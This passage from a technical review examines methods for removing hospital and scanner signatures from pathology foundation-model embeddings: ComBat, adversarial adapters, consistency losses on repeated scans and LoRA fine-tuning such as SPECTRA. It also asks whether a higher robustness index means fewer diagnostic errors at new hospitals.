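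To find out why, Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions so that Gemini also described staining and scanner artefacts. The probe's accuracy rose from 62 to 73 per cent, so the original instructions kept out some hospital information. But 73 per cent is far below 99, which suggests that most of the reduction comes from compressing a group of images into a few sentences.

That compression can also lose biological information. When training and test slides came from the same hospitals, GLMP's AUC for lymph-node tumours was 0.965, compared with 0.986 to 0.994 for the pathology encoders. The result also depends heavily on the model that writes the descriptions. With the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, classification accuracy dropped from 0.91 to 0.74.

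GLMP shows that a representation of tissue can be useful without containing a strong trace of the hospital the image came from. Ordinary encoders contain this trace because of how they turn images into vectors, and a different way of representing the same pixels can largely avoid it.

### Correcting finished embeddings

Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007 to correct batch effects in gene-expression data. Applied to embeddings, it treats each number *z* as the sum of an overall average α, an effect β of the biological class, a shift γ for the hospital, and remaining variation ε that the hospital stretches by a factor δ:

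*z* = α + β + γ + δε

ComBat estimates the shift γ and the stretching δ for each hospital, then removes both. It pulls the estimates towards values typical of the whole embedding, which makes them more stable for hospitals with few samples.

The correction works well if it can separate the hospital's effect from the disease's. Suppose malignancy adds 4 to a number in the embedding and hospital A's stain adds 2. The number is then 6 for malignant slides from A, 2 for benign slides from A, 4 for malignant slides from B and 0 for benign slides from B. The simplest correction subtracts each hospital's average from the values for its slides. The table shows the corrected values for different values of V when each hospital supplies 200 training slides and half of all the slides are malignant.

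| V | Average, A | Average, B | Malignant A | Benign A | Malignant B | Benign B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | No slides | No slides | 0 |

At V = 0, the correction removes the stain's effect without removing the diagnostic signal. At V = 0.5, hospital A's average is higher partly because A has more cancer, and the correction removes that part of the difference too. Slides from A then score 2 below equivalent slides from B, so the hospital effect is as large as before but reversed. At V = 1, the correction gives every training slide the value 0, so the feature is useless for diagnosis.

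A developer can avoid the error at V = 0.5 by giving ComBat the diagnoses, so that it compares only slides with the same diagnosis. This can't help at V = 1, because no calculation can determine how much of the difference of 6 comes from the stain. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* likewise warns that technical and biological variation are hard to distinguish, and that multi-site studies can rarely remove batch effects completely.

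Published results with ComBat conflict. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites PathoROB as evidence that correcting frozen embeddings can improve robustness. But when Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat in their graded test on whole slides, it lowered the area under the curve of accuracy against V (AUCC) in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, pooling method and dataset. The change averaged −0.63 percentage points and varied widely between datasets.

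| Dataset | AUCC rose | AUCC fell | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4SKIN | 2 | 10 | −0.9 |
| CAMELYON16 | 9 | 3 | +1.6 |
| TCGA-BRCA | 1 | 11 | −2.3 |
| TCGA-NSCLC | 2 | 10 | −0.9 |

The largest losses after ComBat were on TCGA-BRCA with KEEP and CONCH, which lost an average of 5.3 points, against 0.8 for the other four encoders. Slide embeddings from KEEP and CONCH grouped least by hospital, so they had the least hospital signal to remove, and ComBat may have removed mainly biological signal instead.

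One difference between the two studies is that PathoROB's datasets are balanced, which makes the hospital's shift easy to estimate. Carretero and colleagues do not specify whether they estimated ComBat's corrections from the correlated training sets or from all the slides, or whether they gave ComBat the diagnoses. If they used the correlated sets without diagnoses, the example above would explain some of the losses. The AUCC combines accuracy with robustness, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that heads relied more on the hospital.

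ComBat also needs slides from each hospital it corrects. If a new hospital sent mostly cancer slides, their average feature values would be unusual for biological reasons, and a correction that didn't account for diagnosis would treat the difference as an effect of staining.

### Training an adapter against a hospital classifier

Adversarial training, which doesn't assume that hospitals differ only by a shift and a scale, uses a small adapter network to transform the frozen embedding while a classifier learns to identify the hospital from the result. A gradient reversal layer updates the adapter to make the hospital harder to identify, and another component keeps the adapter useful for diagnosis.

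*Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Mengliang Zhang, 2026) reports that such an adapter made hospitals much harder to identify and maintained or improved disease classification, especially on data from outside the training domain. The same general approach was less successful in the GLMP study, where it lowered the AUC in nine of twelve comparisons at institutions outside the training set, usually by about 0.01 or less. The two studies used different data and adapters, so the approach's success may depend on how a team sets it up.

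Adversarial training has the same weakness as ComBat when hospital and diagnosis align. At V = 1, any feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data also predicts the hospital, so the adapter cannot suppress hospital information without also suppressing diagnostic information.

### Removing text features from CLIP

Kauffmann and colleagues found that a pasted logo lowered the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP. To repair the encoder, they removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on the pictures with logos rose from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent, and accuracy on the original pictures barely changed, from 85.0 to 85.2 per cent.

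This is good causal evidence, because the intervention targeted one kind of feature and restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The head was trained on the same truck pictures, so changing the encoder was enough to remove the vulnerability.

The same approach worked for the defect detectors that relied on fine-grained image noise. Kauffmann and colleagues added a layer that blurred each image before detection. After the change in image resizing, PatchCore's F1 score was 0.96 with the blur and 0.85 without it. For D2Neighbors, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80.

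A hospital signature would be harder to remove than text features. Recognising a truck rarely requires reading, so a model can do without text features for that task, though not for reading road signs. Features that respond to stain colour or image sharpness may also describe cell nuclei, so removing them could harm performance on almost every pathology task.

### Teaching the head with repeated scans

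The bowel-cancer study described earlier, in which each tumour had six digital versions, also tested a repair in the head. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) used 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients. They kept eight encoders frozen and trained heads to predict survival and spread to the lymph nodes from slides that had each been scanned on more than one scanner.

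The repair adds two terms to the ordinary classification loss. The first is a contrastive loss on the tile features inside the head. It pulls together features of the same piece of tissue from different scanners and pushes apart features from different patients. The second is the squared difference between the final scores for two scans of the same section, so scores of 0.7 and 0.5 add 0.04 before weighting.

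These pairs avoid the problem that makes ComBat fail at high V. Both scans in a pair show the same tissue from the same patient, so diagnosis cannot explain any difference between them. The head can learn which differences are technical even when hospital and diagnosis are strongly correlated in the rest of the data.

Henriksen and colleagues measured inconsistency as the relative standard deviation of a patient's scores across the different versions. In the survival task, average inconsistency without the new losses was 0.52 for Hibou-L, 0.45 for Phikon-v2 and about 0.25 for the other six encoders. With the losses, it fell below 0.2 for Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 and below 0.1 for the other six, so every encoder gave more consistent results with the losses than any encoder did without them.

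Accuracy on external patients stayed similar or improved in the survival task. The improvement was clearer in predicting spread to the lymph nodes, where the average AUC rose significantly for all eight encoders. With Virchow2, the average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, and the share of matching classifications for different versions of the same tumour rose from 83 to 97 per cent.

The encoders did not change, so their embeddings must already have contained enough biological information for more consistent predictions. The heads had been using technical information that they could have learned to ignore. But heads on Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 remained the least consistent in the survival task, so a strong technical signal in the encoder still limits how much head training can help.

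Too much weight on the new losses reduces accuracy. In the extreme case, a head could give every patient the same score, which would be perfectly consistent but clinically useless. The best weight ranged from 20 to 150 in the survival task and from 7.5 to 150 in the lymph-node task, and the best weight for one task was often a poor guide to the best weight for the other. Developers would therefore need suitable tuning data for each new task.

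The test also provides more evidence about familiar scanners than about new ones, because the five scanners in its Norwegian part had also scanned a dataset that the researchers used for tuning. The British slides are a better test of generalisation because they came from another laboratory.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the encoder, since a repaired head helps only one task.

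Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology encoders and raised their average robustness index on PathoROB from 0.72 to 0.87. In Phikon-v2's lymph-node embeddings, fine-tuning reduced the agreement between automatic clusters and hospitals from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the agreement between clusters and diagnoses from 0 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals in this test had contributed data to the fine-tuning.

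The fine-tuned encoders also did slightly better on most measures of biological accuracy. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Linear-probe scores on tile-classification tasks rose for six encoders and fell for four, including UNI2-h (from 86.3 to 85.5).

Filiot and colleagues say these results show no trade-off, which is true of most of the averages but not of every task. They also report a 43 per cent improvement in overall performance, which is easy to misread because it is based on ranks among 20 models. UNI2-h's combined rank improved from 21 to 5, but its gene-activity correlation rose only from 0.414 to 0.429.

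The researchers work at Waiv, a company whose internal encoder, AquaViT, was one of the ten. Filiot was also first author of the paper that introduced Phikon-v2. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, the preprint had no method section as of September 2026, so outsiders could not reproduce the procedure or tell which part of it produced the gains.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a similar repair, SPECTRA, in full. SPECTRA comes from Sophont, which developed OpenMidnight, one of the seven encoders in the study. The training images are from PLISM, a public dataset in which one laboratory stained sections of 46 human tissue types in 13 ways and scanned each on seven machines, so every piece of tissue appears under 91 combinations of stain and scanner. The researchers trained on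 50 of these combinations and kept 41 for testing.

Each training step uses 900 tissue locations, all imaged under the same two combinations of stain and scanner. For a tile from one combination, the network must find the same location among the 900 tiles from the other. All 900 candidates share a stain and a scanner, so recognising either doesn't help. SPECTRA therefore removes the reward that mixed batches give for encoding the stain, which makes it a useful test of the theory of contrastive pretraining described earlier.

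SPECTRA changes the encoder through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving *W* + *BA*. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, a rank of 32 requires 65,536 new parameters instead of about a million. Across the seven encoders, the adapters amounted to 2.7 to 4.4 per cent of the original parameter count.

The average RI rose for every encoder, by 0.048 to 0.366. The table compares the two fine-tuning studies on the five encoders they share.

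| Encoder | RI before | RI, Filiot and colleagues | RI, SPECTRA | Gene activity before | Gene activity, Filiot and colleagues | Gene activity, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.375 | 0.394 | 0.391 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.395 | 0.417 | 0.412 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.403 | 0.414 | 0.409 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.415 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
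| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.414 | 0.429 | 0.424 |

Most encoders ended near 0.9 regardless of where they started. The SPECTRA version of each encoder came from between steps 100 and 200 of fine-tuning, after at most 360,000 images, whereas pretraining typically uses hundreds of millions. Such a quick change suggests that the encoders already represented the tissue well, and that fine-tuning mainly reduced the relative influence of stain and scanner.

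This improvement supports the view that the pretraining objective is a large part of the cause. It did not require correcting the original corpus, and the new images came from a single institution, so a wider range of hospitals cannot explain it. But SPECTRA changed the data as well as the objective. Fine-tuning the same encoders on the same PLISM tiles with their original objectives would be a fairer comparison.

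SPECTRA improved the average AUC on 38 slide-classification tasks for all seven encoders, by 0.009 to 0.038. The clearest loss was on TCGA-uniform, a set of tile-classification tasks from the public cancer archive, where accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also got worse for four encoders.

The lower score on TCGA-uniform has two possible explanations. Many institutions supplied the archive with only certain cancers, so features that reveal the institution also help predict the cancer, and removing them should lower the score. Fine-tuning may also have removed useful biological information. SPECTRA treats adjacent tissue sections with different stains as identical, although they contain slightly different cells, and this could train the encoder to ignore real differences.

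The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations. The share of neighbours with the same cancer type also fell for every encoder on PathoROB's TCGA data, though only by 0.01 to 0.03. Hospital and cancer type are unrelated in that data, so a lost shortcut is a less natural explanation for the fall.

In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a related adapter, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, using strong image alterations instead of repeated scans. The adapted features showed fewer signs of which dataset an image came from, but the researchers conclude only that the features "may" be more robust across domains. Changing an image's colours artificially is cheaper than scanning again, but it can teach an encoder to ignore only the differences that the designers thought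 to imitate.

### Does a higher robustness index mean fewer errors?

SPECTRA used the RI to choose which version of each encoder to keep, so it doesn't treat the increase in RI as an independent finding. The number of errors at hospitals that supplied no training data matters more for patients.

In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the RI on lymph-node tiles and, in a separate experiment, trained heads on data from one Dutch hospital and tested them on data from the other.

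| Encoder | RI | AUC at the other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| GLMP | 0.789 | 0.971 |
| Virchow2 | 0.773 | 0.993 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.697 | 0.991 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.405 | 0.983 |
| UNI2-h | 0.202 | 0.989 |
| Hibou-L | 0.114 | 0.985 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.024 | 0.980 |

Among the six ordinary encoders, those with a higher RI tended to have a higher AUC (rank correlation 0.83). Adding GLMP reduces the correlation to 0.14, because GLMP has the highest RI and the lowest AUC. The differences in AUC are small. Phikon-v2's heads distinguished tumour from normal tissue well at the other hospital, although the hospital of origin almost completely dominates its neighbourhoods.

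In this test, these heads could not learn to predict the diagnosis from the hospital, because all their training tiles came from one hospital. When Zhang and colleagues made hospital and diagnosis completely correlated in the training data, the ordinary encoders failed badly but GLMP did not. A high RI therefore seems to matter more when the training data contain such a correlation.

AUC can also hide errors at a new hospital because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose malignant tiles score 1, benign tiles score −1, and the head classifies every tile scoring above 0 as malignant. If a new scanner adds 1.5 to every score, malignant tiles score 2.5 and benign tiles score 0.5. The AUC is still perfect, but every benign tile is a false positive. The SPECTRA paper cites a study that scanned the same slides on different scanners and found that calibration shifted while AUC stayed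 largely stable.

The graded tests described earlier are more encouraging, because encoders with a higher RI tended to lose less accuracy to a planted shortcut at unseen hospitals. But those encoders were tested as originally released, and the relationship may weaken once developers select encoders for a high RI. An encoder could raise its RI by representing only the tissue classes in the benchmark and dropping finer details, such as those that indicate a mutation. The gains in gene-activity prediction suggest that the fine-tuned encoders kept at least some of these details.

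Henriksen and colleagues provide the best evidence that reducing technical sensitivity also improves predictions for new patients, since they measured both directly on external data. But they repaired heads rather than encoders and did not use the RI. Neither fine-tuning study trained heads on deliberately correlated data and then counted their errors at new hospitals. Running that test on each encoder before and after fine-tuning, with fixed decision thresholds, would show whether the rise in RI prevents errors.
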